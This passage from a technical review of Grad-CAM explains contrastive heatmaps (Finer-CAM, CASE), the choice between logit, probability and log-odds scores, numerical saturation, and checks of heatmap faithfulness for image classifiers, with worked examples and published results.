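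Layer-CAM or GAM with one additional resolution is a sensible first choice, because both need little computation and most of the measured gain in GAM came from the second layer. Poly-CAM is worth the extra computation for a few important images where highlights outside the last layer's map would be distracting. Adding plain Grad-CAM maps is a poor default, since it lowered the overlap in most of the tests by Barkan and colleagues and on VGG-16.

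The last layer's map should appear next to the combined map so that readers can see which highlights the earlier layers added. Any added highlight should pass an occlusion test before it is used as evidence for an important conclusion.

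## Evidence that several classes share

Whichever layer or averaging is used, Grad-CAM usually explains one class's logit. The map therefore shows which features raised that logit, but it doesn't show which features made the network choose this class over another. Features that raise the scores of several classes often dominate the map, while the small feature that decides between two similar classes can be faint.

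Suppose a network uses two channels to distinguish a target bird species from a similar rival species. The body channel has a weight of 1.0 for both species. The wing channel has a weight of 0.4 for the target and 0 for the rival. Each channel has an activation of 1 at one position and 0 elsewhere, and each logit is the sum of the weighted activations.

The target's logit is 1.4 and the rival's is 1.0. Grad-CAM gives the body a value of 1.0 and the wing 0.4, so the body is the brightest part of the map, although it adds equally to both logits. The target's lead of 0.4 comes entirely from the wing. Subtracting the rival's channel weights in full leaves 0 for the body and 0.4 for the wing. Subtracting 0.6 times those weights leaves both parts equally bright, at 0.4.

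*Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) makes the same point with a linear classifier. If we add the same amount to one feature's weight for every class, all the logits shift equally and the probabilities stay the same, but the feature's contribution to each logit changes. Two networks can therefore make identical predictions on every image and still have different Grad-CAM maps. The difference between two classes' weights stays the same, because the added amount cancels.

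### Nearly identical maps for similar classes

In one of Wang and Wang's examples, a network shown a photograph of a black-footed albatross gave the northern fulmar, a similar seabird, a probability of 0.731 and the albatross only 0.221. The Grad-CAM maps for both species highlighted the bird. Wang and Wang then blurred the regions with negative values in the albatross map. This should have raised the albatross's probability, but it fell below 0.05, and the fulmar's rose to about 0.95. The remaining regions supported both species, but they supported the fulmar more.

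Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiments on CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. They randomly picked images whose second most probable class had a probability above 0.1. The Grad-CAM maps for the top two classes were again very similar and differed mainly in the strength of their positive and negative areas.

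*CASE* measures this similarity over many images. For each correctly classified image, it takes the brightest 5% of pixels in each of the maps for the two most probable classes and calculates what fraction the two sets share. Two unrelated selections of this size would share about 5%. A method passes if the typical overlap is significantly below 50%, which is a lenient threshold. Grad-CAM failed on ResNet-50, VGG-19 and ConvNeXt. On DenseNet-201 it passed only at the last convolution, which supplies few of the channels that reach the head.

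The original Grad-CAM experiments could hardly have revealed the problem of shared evidence. Selvaraju and colleagues asked online workers which class a visualization explained, using photographs with exactly two kinds of annotated object. A map can separate a cat from a dog by highlighting the right animal, since the two occupy different places, but it has to separate two possible species for the same bird by highlighting different parts of that bird.

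### Finer-CAM

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, keep the Grad-CAM calculation and change the score. Instead of the target's logit $y^c$, they differentiate its difference from the logit $y^d$ of a similar class:

$$\alpha_k^{c,d}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial\,(y^c-\gamma\,y^d)}{\partial A^k_{ij}}=\alpha_k^c-\gamma\,\alpha_k^d$$

The comparison strength $\gamma$ sets how much of the rival class's weights to subtract. Setting it to 0 gives ordinary Grad-CAM, and setting it to 1 subtracts them in full. The method needs no image of the rival class because it uses the network's weights for that class.

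In one example, the target is a blue grosbeak and the rival is a grandala, another blue bird. Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the body for both species, whereas Finer-CAM highlighted the wings, where their colours differ. The region Finer-CAM highlights also depends on the rival. For the Andean siskin, a yellow bird, Grad-CAM highlighted the neck and chest, but the three most similar classes also have yellow bodies. When Finer-CAM compared the siskin with each of them in turn, it highlighted the wing, the head and the back respectively.

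By default, Finer-CAM averages over the three most similar classes:

$$L^c=\text{ReLU}\Big(\frac{1}{3}\sum_{d}\sum_k \alpha_k^{c,d}A^k\Big)$$

This is the same as subtracting $\gamma$ times the rivals' average channel weights. A feature that separates the target from only one rival therefore remains, but it gets less weight than in a comparison with that rival alone.

Subtracting two finished heatmaps gives a different result because each has already been through a ReLU and normalisation. The ReLU removes negative values. If a beak lowers the target's logit by 0.2 and the rival's by 1.0, it favours the target by 0.8, but it is blank in both finished maps and so in their difference. Normalisation rescales each map separately. If the body's weight were 1.0 for the target and 0.5 for the rival, it would contribute 0.5 to the target's lead, more than the wing. But each finished map would give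 the body a value of 1, so subtracting them would erase it. Finer-CAM subtracts the weights before either step.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, after adding a linear classifier. Their main measure is the relative confidence drop. They mask the brightest pixels and subtract the fall in the rival's probability from the fall in the target's:

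$$RD=(p^c-p^c_\star)-(p^d-p^d_\star)$$

The star marks the probabilities after masking. A high value means the masked pixels supported the target more than they supported the most similar class. The table also includes localisation, measured as the share of the map inside the object's bounding box, and the deletion score, where lower is better.

| Dataset | Relative drop, 5% masked: Grad-CAM / Finer-CAM | Localisation: Grad-CAM / Finer-CAM | Deletion: Grad-CAM / Finer-CAM |
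|---|---|---|---|
| Birds-525 | 0.174 / 0.192 | not measured | 0.079 / 0.076 |
| CUB-200 | 0.101 / 0.112 | 0.582 / 0.629 | 0.024 / 0.024 |
| Cars | 0.055 / 0.060 | 0.561 / 0.565 | 0.024 / 0.024 |
| Aircraft | 0.097 / 0.113 | 0.608 / 0.614 | 0.039 / 0.039 |
| Fish | 0.177 / 0.193 | not measured | 0.037 / 0.039 |

Finer-CAM's gains over Grad-CAM are consistent but modest. On Birds-525, masking Finer-CAM's brightest pixels narrowed the target class's lead over its rival by 1.8 percentage points more than masking Grad-CAM's. Localisation scores improved clearly only on CUB-200, and they don't show whether a map highlights the decisive feature, because any map that stays inside the bounding box gets a perfect score. Zhang and colleagues argue that deletion scores barely changed because the metric doesn't include the rival class and keeps removing pixels long after the small details have disappeared.

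The relative drop also favours Finer-CAM by design. On Birds-525, using only the second most probable class as the rival gave the highest value, 0.198. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this choice directly optimises the measure. Using the fourth most probable class instead gave 0.174, no better than Grad-CAM. The relative drop peaked at a comparison strength of 0.8, but Finer-CAM's default is 0.6. In the bird example, that default would still leave the body as bright as the wing.

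Finer-CAM doesn't help when no other class competes closely with the target class, so its map then looks much like Grad-CAM's. It also failed on some photographs in which Grad-CAM had highlighted large areas away from the object. Zhang and colleagues found that this often happened when the classifier's prediction was wrong, which is when a user is most likely to want an explanation.

### Other contrasts

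Contrasting classes predates Finer-CAM. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) changed layer-wise relevance propagation because the plain version produced the same map for "zebra" and "African elephant" in a photograph of both. AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2024) describe Contrast-CAM, which they introduced with two colleagues in 2020. It computes a loss between the predicted class and a chosen alternative, then backpropagates that loss to the last convolutional layer.

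These methods need a rule for choosing the rival classes. In Wang and Wang's tests on CUB-200, subtracting the average of all other classes gave almost the same result as ordinary Grad-CAM, because the contributions of the 199 other classes largely cancelled out. Training with the usual softmax loss encourages this, because each gradient step changes a feature's final-layer weights by amounts that add up to zero over the classes, so the average weight hardly changes.

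Subtracting only the score of the strongest competing class gives a clear contrast but ignores the third class. In one photograph, the bird's head supported both the most probable class, the groove-billed ani, and the third, the shiny cowbird, but it supported the cowbird more. Comparing the ani with the second class alone could not show this. Differentiating the target class's probability contrasts it with all the other classes, weighted by their probabilities.

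*CASE* chooses the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target on validation images. It then averages their gradients and removes the part of the target's gradient that points in the same direction. If $g_c$ is the target's gradient and $\bar g$ is the rivals' average, the remainder is

$$g_c^{\perp}=g_c-\frac{\langle g_c,\bar g\rangle}{\lVert\bar g\rVert^2}\,\bar g.$$

In the bird example, this gives the same result as full subtraction. But if the rival's body weight were 0.5, full subtraction would leave 0.5 for the body and 0.4 for the wing. *CASE* would double the rival's weights before subtracting them, which would remove the body from the map even though it supplies more than half of the target's lead. *CASE* therefore shows how the target's mix of features differs from the rival's, while Finer-CAM with $\gamma=1$ shows which features made up the difference between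 the scores.

*CASE* passed its own overlap test on all four networks, but this is weak evidence of faithfulness. A method that highlighted random, unrelated patches for each class would also pass. Full subtraction would pass too when each of the top two classes is the other's rival, because the two maps are then exact opposites before the ReLU and no position can be positive in both.

Other methods change more than the score. *DiffCAM* (2025) compares an image with a reference group of examples, which can belong to the same class as the image. This could help explain an unusual member of a class, for which there is no rival logit to subtract. *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) finds contrasting regions by changing the image. In a study, its explanations increased users' confidence, but that doesn't show that the explanations were right.

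### When shared features belong in the map

Features that several classes share raise the target's logit, although Zhang and colleagues treat them as a distraction. A map meant to show what raised the score is therefore faithful when it includes them, and removing them makes it less complete.

In one example from the grid test used by Rao and colleagues, two of the four photographs showed different breeds of dog, and the network had classified each one correctly on its own. In the grid, covering parts of either dog changed the logit for the first dog's breed. The test counts any brightness on the second dog as an error, even though that dog influenced the score. Rao and colleagues therefore consider it unclear whether highlighting that dog is unfaithful. Their networks with separate heads remove this ambiguity.

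Shared evidence also separates both similar classes from everything else. Add a third class, "drone", to the bird example, with a logit of 0.8 that comes entirely from the sky. The target's probability is then 45%. Covering the body lowers it to 32%, and "drone" becomes the most probable class. Covering the wing lowers it to 35% and leaves the two species tied. The two ways of measuring the effect disagree about which part matters more:

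| Covered part | Fall in the target's probability | Relative confidence drop |
|---|---|---|
| Body | 13.4 points | 4.4 points |
| Wing | 9.6 points | 14.9 points |

A contrastive map can therefore do worse on an ordinary masking test even when it correctly shows what separates two classes. This may explain the VGG-19 result in *CASE*, where masking the brightest 5% of pixels in the CASE map lowered the predicted class's probability by 13.2 points, compared with 13.3 for Grad-CAM and 15.4 for Layer-CAM. On the other three networks, CASE and Grad-CAM did not differ significantly.

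In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that each question about a prediction needs its own test. "Why husky?", "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" and "Why dog?" have different answers, and features shared by all dogs answer the last one. To test comparisons between two classes, they mask the highlighted pixels in steps and measure the difference between the classes' probabilities. On ResNet-50 and ImageNet, a contrastive version of Grad-CAM scored 22.6, Integrated Gradients 13.5, and a method that combines gradients from several layers 25.1. All the versions tested were adapted to the contrastive question, so the results don't show how much the contrast improved Grad-CAM.

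The strongest reason to keep the ordinary map is that a contrastive map can hide a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues show a bird on a beach, where Grad-CAM highlighted the background and Finer-CAM suppressed it because similar species had the same habitat. They describe this as removing noise, but if the network relied on the beach to recognise all of these species, someone checking it for bias needs to see the beach. The ordinary map is better for finding such shortcuts, although a contrastive map better explains a choice between two similar classes. Eshghi and colleagues recommend comparing a class with its closest alternative in many fine-grained tasks, which is sensible as long as the ordinary map appears beside the contrastive one.

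### Evidence against a class

Grad-CAM's final ReLU removes the regions that lowered the logit. When Eriksson and colleagues left out the ReLU, these regions were larger than the positive ones in every image they displayed. Negating the gradient recovers them, as Selvaraju and colleagues did in their counterfactual maps.

A negated map shows what lowered the target's logit. It is easy to mistake for a map of the rival's evidence, but it can miss a feature that raises both logits and favours the rival by raising its logit more. Suppose the bird also has a beak channel, with an activation of 1 and a weight of 0.2 for the target and 0.5 for the rival. The target's logit is now 1.6 and the rival's is 1.5. The table shows the map values after the ReLU for four scores.

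| Differentiated score | What the map shows | Body | Wing | Beak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y^c$ | What raised the target's logit | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| $-y^c$ | What lowered the target's logit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $y^c-y^d$ | What favoured the target over the rival | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| $y^d-y^c$ | What favoured the rival over the target | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

The negated map is blank, although the beak nearly changed the decision. In the ordinary map, the beak looks like weak support for the target. Only the reversed difference shows that the beak favoured the rival. Zhang and colleagues found that this reversal could locate traits of the similar class in photographs of the target. It is especially useful for a misclassified image, with the correct class as $c$ and the predicted class as $d$.

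A negated map can lead to the opposite mistake. If a region lowered the target's and the rival's logits equally, it didn't affect the choice between them, but the map can still suggest that it counted against the target in that comparison. The two differences in the table avoid both errors, but only for the chosen pair of classes.

### Classifiers with a single output

Many two-class models have only one output, for instance a logit $y$ for "disease". The sigmoid function turns it into a probability:

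$$p=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-y)}$$

In a model with a single output for disease, a positive logit means that disease is more likely than not. Wang and Wang prove that the weights of this model are equivalent to the difference between the two sets of weights in a two-output softmax model. Grad-CAM on the single logit is therefore already contrastive, because it shows what favoured disease over no disease.

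A network with a single disease output has no separate score for the absence of disease. If it predicts "no disease", the ordinary map still shows whatever raised the disease logit, however little that was. Normalisation can turn a maximum value of 0.01 into a bright spot, which a reader might mistake for the reason behind the negative result. Software that explains the highest-scoring class by default will produce this map without warning, because there is only one score to choose. Differentiating $-y$ instead shows what lowered the disease score.

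Sometimes neither map can explain the decision. Suppose the final layer has a constant term of −3 and its features respond only to signs of disease. On a healthy scan, every feature is zero and the probability of disease is 4.7%. The network predicts "no disease" because no feature responded anywhere in the image, so both maps are correctly blank, and highlighting any region would be misleading.

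In a model with separate logits for "normal" and "disease", only the difference between them affects the probabilities. A map of the "normal" logit can include features that raise both logits. Explaining the difference is safer and makes the maps comparable with those from a single-output model.

The features a two-class model learns for one class also depend on the other class. Meng and colleagues trained networks to separate each of the 20 PASCAL VOC classes from each of the others and computed Grad-CAM heatmaps for the images. For bottles, the heatmaps' overlap with the outlined objects was 40.2% when the other class was chairs and 18.7% when it was horses. Each pair had its own network, so the maps differ partly because the networks learned different features. A map from a "disease" model should come with a description of the images that counted as "no disease". If those images all came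 from healthy people, the map may highlight signs that the disease shares with many other illnesses.

A model that can report several diseases at once usually has a separate sigmoid for each one, so evidence for one disease need not count against another. Subtracting one disease's logit from another's can still show how the evidence for them differs, but it doesn't explain a choice between the two, because the network scores each disease separately.

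## Differentiating the logit or the probability

Finer-CAM and similar methods require someone to choose the rival classes. Differentiating the target class's probability instead of its logit contrasts the class with all the others automatically. Selvaraju and colleagues defined Grad-CAM with the logit, but practice varies. *CE-FAM* (2025), for example, gives the Grad-CAM formula with the softmax probability. Some classifiers end in a softmax layer, so code that differentiates the model's output uses the probability even if the user intended the logit.

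Differentiating the logit instead of the probability can move the brightest spot in the map. Logit maps can change even when the network's predictions stay the same. Probability maps can fail when the network assigns nearly all the probability to one class.

### Adding the same amount to every logit

Wang and Wang's linear classifier showed that a shift common to all the logits can change Grad-CAM maps without changing any prediction. The shift can be any function $g$ of the feature maps, as long as every class gets the same one:

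$$\frac{\exp(y^c+g)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(y^{c'}+g)}=\frac{\exp(g)\exp(y^c)}{\exp(g)\sum_{c'}\exp(y^{c'})}=p_c$$

The gradient of each logit does change, because it now includes the gradient of $g$:

$$\frac{\partial (y^c+g)}{\partial A^k_{ij}}=\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}+\frac{\partial g}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) uses this argument to show that logit gradients can have almost any structure without affecting a classifier's outputs. The paper considers gradients with respect to pixels, but the algebra is the same for feature maps.

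Take the target species, its rival and the drone again, this time with these contributions to each logit:

| Part of the image | Target | Rival | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Wing | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Sky | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Logit | 2.3 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The target's logit map is brightest on the body. In a second network, the sky contributes 5 to every logit instead of 0.5. All three logits are 4.5 higher and the probabilities are still 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the sky is now the brightest part of the target's logit map.

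Lerma and Lucas (2023) did this to a VGG-19 in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*. Without retraining the network or changing its probabilities, they made every logit also depend on one corner of the last layer's feature maps. For a photograph of a soccer ball, the logit map highlighted the ball in the original network and the corner in the modified one. The modified network's logit map also highlighted the corner when they explained the class "maze" instead, and again in a photograph of a dog. The probability maps did not change.

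Lerma and Lucas made this change on purpose, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so extreme. Training with the softmax loss hardly changes a feature's average final-layer weight across classes, so a large common component doesn't build up. Deliberate tampering is a more realistic concern for someone auditing a downloaded model, because testing its predictions would not expose the change, though comparing the logit and probability maps might.

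Srinivas and Fleuret also asked why logit gradients usually look sensible when nothing in the softmax requires it. They suggest that a classifier's logits implicitly model what images of each class look like. When they trained a ResNet-18 to strengthen this property, its pixel gradients identified unimportant pixels better, but its accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. They advise against using logit gradients to explain classifiers. Their experiments did not include Grad-CAM, so the case against using logits in Grad-CAM rests on the algebra and on Lerma and Lucas's demonstration.

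*Beyond Softmax* (2025) instead proposes keeping the softmax head for the prediction and taking the heatmap's weights from an added branch with sigmoid outputs. Adding the same amount to every logit changes the sigmoid outputs, so training can correct such a shift. However, the heatmap then explains the added branch, not the head that chose the class.

### The map for the probability

A class's probability depends on every logit. It rises with the class's own logit and falls as any other logit rises:

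$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial y^c}=p_c(1-p_c),\qquad \frac{\partial p_c}{\partial y^d}=-p_c\,p_d\quad(d\neq c)$$

Since the probabilities add up to one, $1-p_c$ is the sum of the other classes' probabilities. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}=p_c\sum_{d\neq c}p_d\left(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}-\frac{\partial y^d}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right).$$

Grad-CAM's next steps, averaging the gradients and taking the weighted sum of the feature maps, are both linear, so the same relationship holds for the maps. If $M^c$ is the logit map for class $c$ before the ReLU, the probability map before the ReLU is

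$$M^c_{\text{prob}}=p_c\sum_{d\neq c}p_d\,(M^c-M^d).$$

Cai proves this for Grad-CAM at any layer and notes that it also holds for HiResCAM. It doesn't hold for Layer-CAM, which removes negative gradients before summing. The formula also explains why Lerma and Lucas's probability maps did not change. Their modification added the same map to $M^c$ and to every $M^d$, so the added map cancelled in each difference.

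In the bird example, the difference between the target and the rival has a weight of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and the difference between the target and the drone has a weight of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The probability map is therefore

$$0.18\,(M^{\text{target}}-M^{\text{rival}})+0.06\,(M^{\text{target}}-M^{\text{drone}}).$$

The body adds equally to both species' logits, so only the comparison with the drone contributes, and the body gets 0.06 × 1.1 = 0.066. The wing favours the target in both comparisons and gets 0.24 × 0.7 = 0.168, while the sky gets 0.

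| Part of the image | Logit map, normalised | Probability map, normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Body | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| Wing | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Sky | 0.45 | 0 |

The body stays in the probability map because it helps rule out the drone. Comparing the target with only the rival would remove the body from the map.

With only two classes, the sum has a single term, and the probability map is the difference between the two logit maps multiplied by $p_c p_d$, a factor that normalisation removes. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) also argues for explaining differences between logits. Softmax outputs add up to one, so the gradient of the target's probability equals minus the sum of the other probabilities' gradients. The paper claims the same relation for logits, for the same reason, but it does not generally hold for them because they have no fixed sum.

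For a model with a single sigmoid output, the gradient of the probability is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the logit. The logit and the probability therefore give the same normalised map, apart from numerical error. This also holds for each output of a model with a separate sigmoid for every disease.

### Near-certain predictions

Rewriting the probability map shows what happens to its size as the network becomes more certain:

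$$M^c_{\text{prob}}=p_c(1-p_c)\left(M^c-\sum_{d\neq c}\frac{p_d}{1-p_c}M^d\right)$$

The part in large brackets compares the target with a weighted average of the other classes. The factor in front is 0.24 when the probability is 0.6, about 0.01 when it is 0.99, and about one millionth when it is 0.999999. This shrinking is called saturation. A probability near 1 has almost no room to rise, so small changes in the feature maps barely affect it.

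In exact arithmetic this would be harmless, because normalisation would remove the factor, but networks usually run in 32-bit arithmetic, in which the numbers just below 1 are about $6\times10^{-8}$ apart. If the true probability is $1-10^{-7}$, rounding can change $1-p_c$ by up to 30%. Within about $3\times10^{-8}$ of 1, the probability rounds to exactly 1.

The usual backward pass through a softmax then calculates the target's own term, $p_c(1-p_c)$, as zero, but the other classes' terms, $-p_c p_d$, remain as tiny negative numbers. The target's logit map drops out, leaving $-\sum_{d\neq c}p_d M^d$. This sum can be positive where the other classes' maps are negative, and normalisation will scale it up to look like an ordinary heatmap.

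Many implementations guard against division by zero by adding a small constant $\varepsilon$ when they normalise a map $L$:

$$L_{\text{norm}}=\frac{L-\min L}{\max L-\min L+\varepsilon}$$

This replaces amplified noise with a dark map. If $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-8}$ and the map's values span a range of $10^{-8}$, the brightest point is only 0.5. If they span $10^{-10}$, it is about 0.01 and the map looks blank. A reader could easily conclude that the network found no evidence for the class, even though its predicted probability was close to 1.

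Lucas, Lerma and colleagues (2022), in *RSI-Grad-CAM*, measured how often this happens. They ran a VGG-19 on 12,525 ImageNet photographs it had classified correctly and computed maps from its softmax outputs. Before normalisation, Grad-CAM's values were very close to zero. With $\varepsilon$ set to $10^{-8}$, some maps remained nearly black, and these came from images with probabilities close to 1. For a photograph of guitar picks recognised with 100% probability, the map was too faint to see.

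Their replacement, RSI-Grad-CAM, starts from a black image and changes it into the real one in small steps. At each step, it multiplies every gradient in the target layer by the change in the corresponding activation. A channel's weight is the sum of these products over the steps, averaged over the positions. The probability has to climb from near 0 to near 1 somewhere along the way, and the gradients are large there, so the weights don't vanish.

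RSI-Grad-CAM avoided the dark maps, but it needs a forward and a backward pass for every step, and its weights depend on the choice of a black starting image. At the last layer, it was only slightly better than Grad-CAM at preserving the network's confidence when just the highlighted part of the image remained. The comparison used probabilities for Grad-CAM and kept only the positive gradients, so it doesn't show that RSI-Grad-CAM improves on the original Grad-CAM. Lucas and colleagues mention that removing the softmax is another way to avoid saturation at the output. Their method may still help when a unit inside the classification head saturates, which removing the softmax doesn't fix.

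### Log-probability and log-odds

Taking the logarithm of the probability seems an obvious remedy, but it only helps with unlikely classes. Its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \log p_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}=\frac{1}{p_c}\,\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

For any one image and class, $1/p_c$ is a single number that multiplies all the channel weights equally, so the normalised map stays the same. In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) found that the two scores generally gave Grad-CAM maps that looked the same. In their illustrated example, the two scores gave different maps for RSI-Grad-CAM, where the probability changes from step to step.

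Differentiating the logarithm of the probability instead of the probability itself reduces the factor $p_c(1-p_c)$ to $1-p_c$. VGG-16 gave "boxer" a probability of about $10^{-20}$ in Selvaraju and colleagues' altered photograph, so the gradient of the probability would have been tiny, but the gradient of its logarithm would have been an ordinary size. The logarithm is therefore useful for explaining the correct class of a misclassified image when the network gave that class a very low probability. For a near-certain class, $1/p_c$ is almost 1, so the logarithm makes almost no difference.

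The log-odds remove the whole factor:

$$\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}=y^c-\log\sum_{d\neq c}\exp(y^d)$$

The Grad-CAM map for this score is the part in large brackets in the previous section's formula, so it has the same normalised values as the probability map but doesn't shrink as the network becomes certain. In the bird example, it gives 0.275 for the body, 0.7 for the wing and 0 for the sky, in the same proportions as before.

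The right-hand side should be computed directly from the logits, because calculating $1-p_c$ from a rounded probability would reintroduce the error. If the software provides only probabilities, $\log p_c-\log\sum_{d\neq c}p_d$ is a good substitute, because it adds the small probabilities instead of subtracting a large one from 1.

Using the log-odds solves the numerical problem, but the contrast may still not be very informative. Suppose a network gives the target a probability of 0.999999 and divides the remaining millionth among the other classes. The map then compares the target mostly with the class that received the largest share of that millionth, even though no other class was a serious alternative. A slightly different photograph might have a different runner-up and therefore a different map.

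### Evidence for each score

Lerma and Lucas argue that probabilities are the better choice in principle. Training compares the probabilities with the correct answer, and for a correctly classified image, the gradient of the target's probability is enough to work out how a feature affects the loss. The loss also depends on all the other logits, so the gradient of one logit is not enough. Even so, they suggest logits for methods prone to vanishing gradients, including Grad-CAM, and probabilities for methods that collect gradients along a path, such as Integrated Gradients and RSI-Grad-CAM.

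Differentiating the probability completely protects a map from a shift common to all the logits, but not from other changes to the model. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a very small but rapidly oscillating function to the loss can change its gradients greatly while hardly changing its value.

Cai's experiments show both faults. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, ResNet-18's logit map for "tiger cat" also highlighted the dog, but the probability map did not. In a photograph of an axolotl that the network recognised with a probability above $1-10^{-15}$, the logit map highlighted the animal and the probability map failed.

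To get the benefits of both, Cai adds the logit to the log-probability, a score called ReST. Its map is

$$M^c_{\text{ReST}}=M^c+\sum_{d\neq c}p_d\,(M^c-M^d).$$

When the network is nearly certain, the second term vanishes and the ordinary logit map remains. But the first term also makes the map sensitive to common shifts again. In the bird example, the sky keeps a value of 0.5, and the body is again the brightest part.

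Cai compared the three scores on ResNet-18 over the ImageNet validation images. The first two measures keep only the highlighted part of the image, and the last one masks it.

| Score | Average drop (lower is better) | Average increase (higher is better) | Drop after masking (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 30.2% | 23.7% | 42.2% |
| Probability | 32.6% | 21.4% | 38.9% |
| ReST | 18.7% | 33.9% | 51.9% |

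Logits did slightly better than probabilities on all three measures. ReST did much better than both. However, its maps were also brighter, averaging 0.39 compared with 0.28 for logits, and this could account for some of the gain.

A benchmark in which the cause of the prediction is known favours probabilities instead. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, trained networks to predict a chosen class whenever an image contained a certain pattern, called the trigger. They then made attribution maps for that prediction and replaced the highest-ranked pixels with those from the same image without the trigger. A good map ranks the trigger highly, so the replacement removes it and the network stops predicting the chosen class.

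Yang and colleagues found that CAM-type methods generally did better with probabilities, while methods that integrate gradients along a path did better with logits. They therefore recommend probabilities for Grad-CAM and logits for Integrated Gradients, the reverse of Lerma and Lucas's advice.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Lerma and Lucas recommend logits for Grad-CAM because of saturation, which causes the most trouble when someone normalises and displays a map. Yang and colleagues used only the order of the pixels, which doesn't change when a map is multiplied by a tiny positive number, unless rounding interferes. Their task also suits a contrastive score, because the trigger is what separates the chosen class from the image's true class.

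The benchmark is limited as evidence about Grad-CAM because it tested only two CAM-type methods, Grad-CAM and FullGrad, and left out the final ReLU. The difference between the two scores also shrank as the number of classes grew, from 10 in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in ImageNet. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the softmax spreading probability over more classes. If many unrelated classes share the remaining probability, their maps may largely cancel out, leaving a map close to the target's logit map.

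### Choosing a score

The right score depends on the question the map has to answer:

| Question | Score to differentiate |
|---|---|
| What raised this class's score, including features it shares with other classes? | The class's logit |
| What favoured this class over all the others? | The log-odds, computed from the logits |
| What favoured this class over one particular rival? | The difference between their logits |
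| What raised the score of a single sigmoid output? | That output's logit |

The logit is a sensible default for finding shortcuts, which a contrastive score can hide. The log-odds are better for explaining why the network chose one class over the others, and they usually make the plain probability unnecessary. If the network is nearly certain and no other class is plausible, the logit map is easier to interpret.

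Both maps are worth computing from the same forward pass when the conclusion is important. A region that is bright in the logit map but dark in the log-odds map probably raised the other classes' logits about as much as the target's. If the same region shows this pattern for every image and class, the network may have a large shift common to all classes' logits, and its logit maps warrant more caution.

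Before using existing Grad-CAM code, a useful check is to add up the model's outputs for one image. If a classifier with several mutually exclusive classes gives outputs that are all positive and sum to 1, the code is almost certainly differentiating a probability. The logits are then usually available from the layer before the softmax. They can't be recovered from the probabilities alone, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

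## Checking a heatmap before relying on it

Even with a sensible layer and score, a heatmap can misrepresent which parts of the image the network used. The most common check compares the map with a hand-drawn outline of the object. In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin argue that this comparison can't measure faithfulness. If a network recognises trains by the rails, a faithful map highlights the rails and scores worse than a map that wrongly highlights the train.

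Asking people to outline the evidence instead of the object doesn't help, because they can't see which regions a network used without an explanation method. Draelos and Carin conclude that only a proof can establish that a method is faithful to a type of network. With such a proof, low overlap between the map and the object shows that the network relies on the surroundings rather than that the map is wrong. Few users can meet this standard, since the HiResCAM proof covers only heads with a single fully connected layer. For other networks, tests can show that a map is wrong but not that it is right.

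Overlap still matters when people use the map to find something. A radiologist who uses a heatmap to decide where to look for a tumour needs it to mark the tumour. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, explains that people read a map that highlights the lesion as evidence that the classifier used the cancer. A map must mark the lesion to support this reading, but that isn't proof, because the classifier may rely on other tissue.

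A localisation score also needs a chance level, since a large lesion is easier to hit by accident. Jaheen compares the map's average brightness inside and outside the lesion. Apart from a small correction that keeps the value finite, the score is

$$\lambda=\log_2\frac{\text{mean brightness in the lesion}}{\text{mean brightness in the rest of the breast}}.$$

The score is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the map's average brightness inside the lesion and its average brightness in the rest of the breast. A uniform map scores 0 for a lesion of any size, and the score rises by 1 each time the ratio doubles. If a lesion covers 2% of the breast and contains 8% of the map's total brightness, the ratio is about 4.3 and the score is 2.1.

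A map can score above chance without using the network. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) tested maps for a detector of AI-generated photographs on 200 photographs that contained an AI edit. Its control was a simple map of each photograph's edges. The edge map's highest point fell on the edited region in 65% of cases, more often than for any attribution method that produced a usable map for every photograph. For a version of Grad-CAM for vision transformers, the figure was 9.8%.

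### Covering parts of the image

Most tests of faithfulness change the image and run the network again. Occlusion, which Selvaraju and colleagues used as their reference, covers the image one patch at a time. It tests the whole network, so it can detect evidence that bypasses the target layer and show when upsampling has misplaced a highlight. But it is slow, taking 45 seconds per map in Kuturin and colleagues' tests, compared with less than 0.2 seconds for Grad-CAM.

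Occlusion can miss evidence that occurs twice. Suppose a network recognises a bicycle whenever it detects at least one wheel. Covering either wheel alone leaves the score unchanged, so the occlusion map is blank on both. Only covering both at once shows that the score depends on the wheels. A small patch can also miss evidence, because it may leave enough of a pattern visible for the network to recognise.

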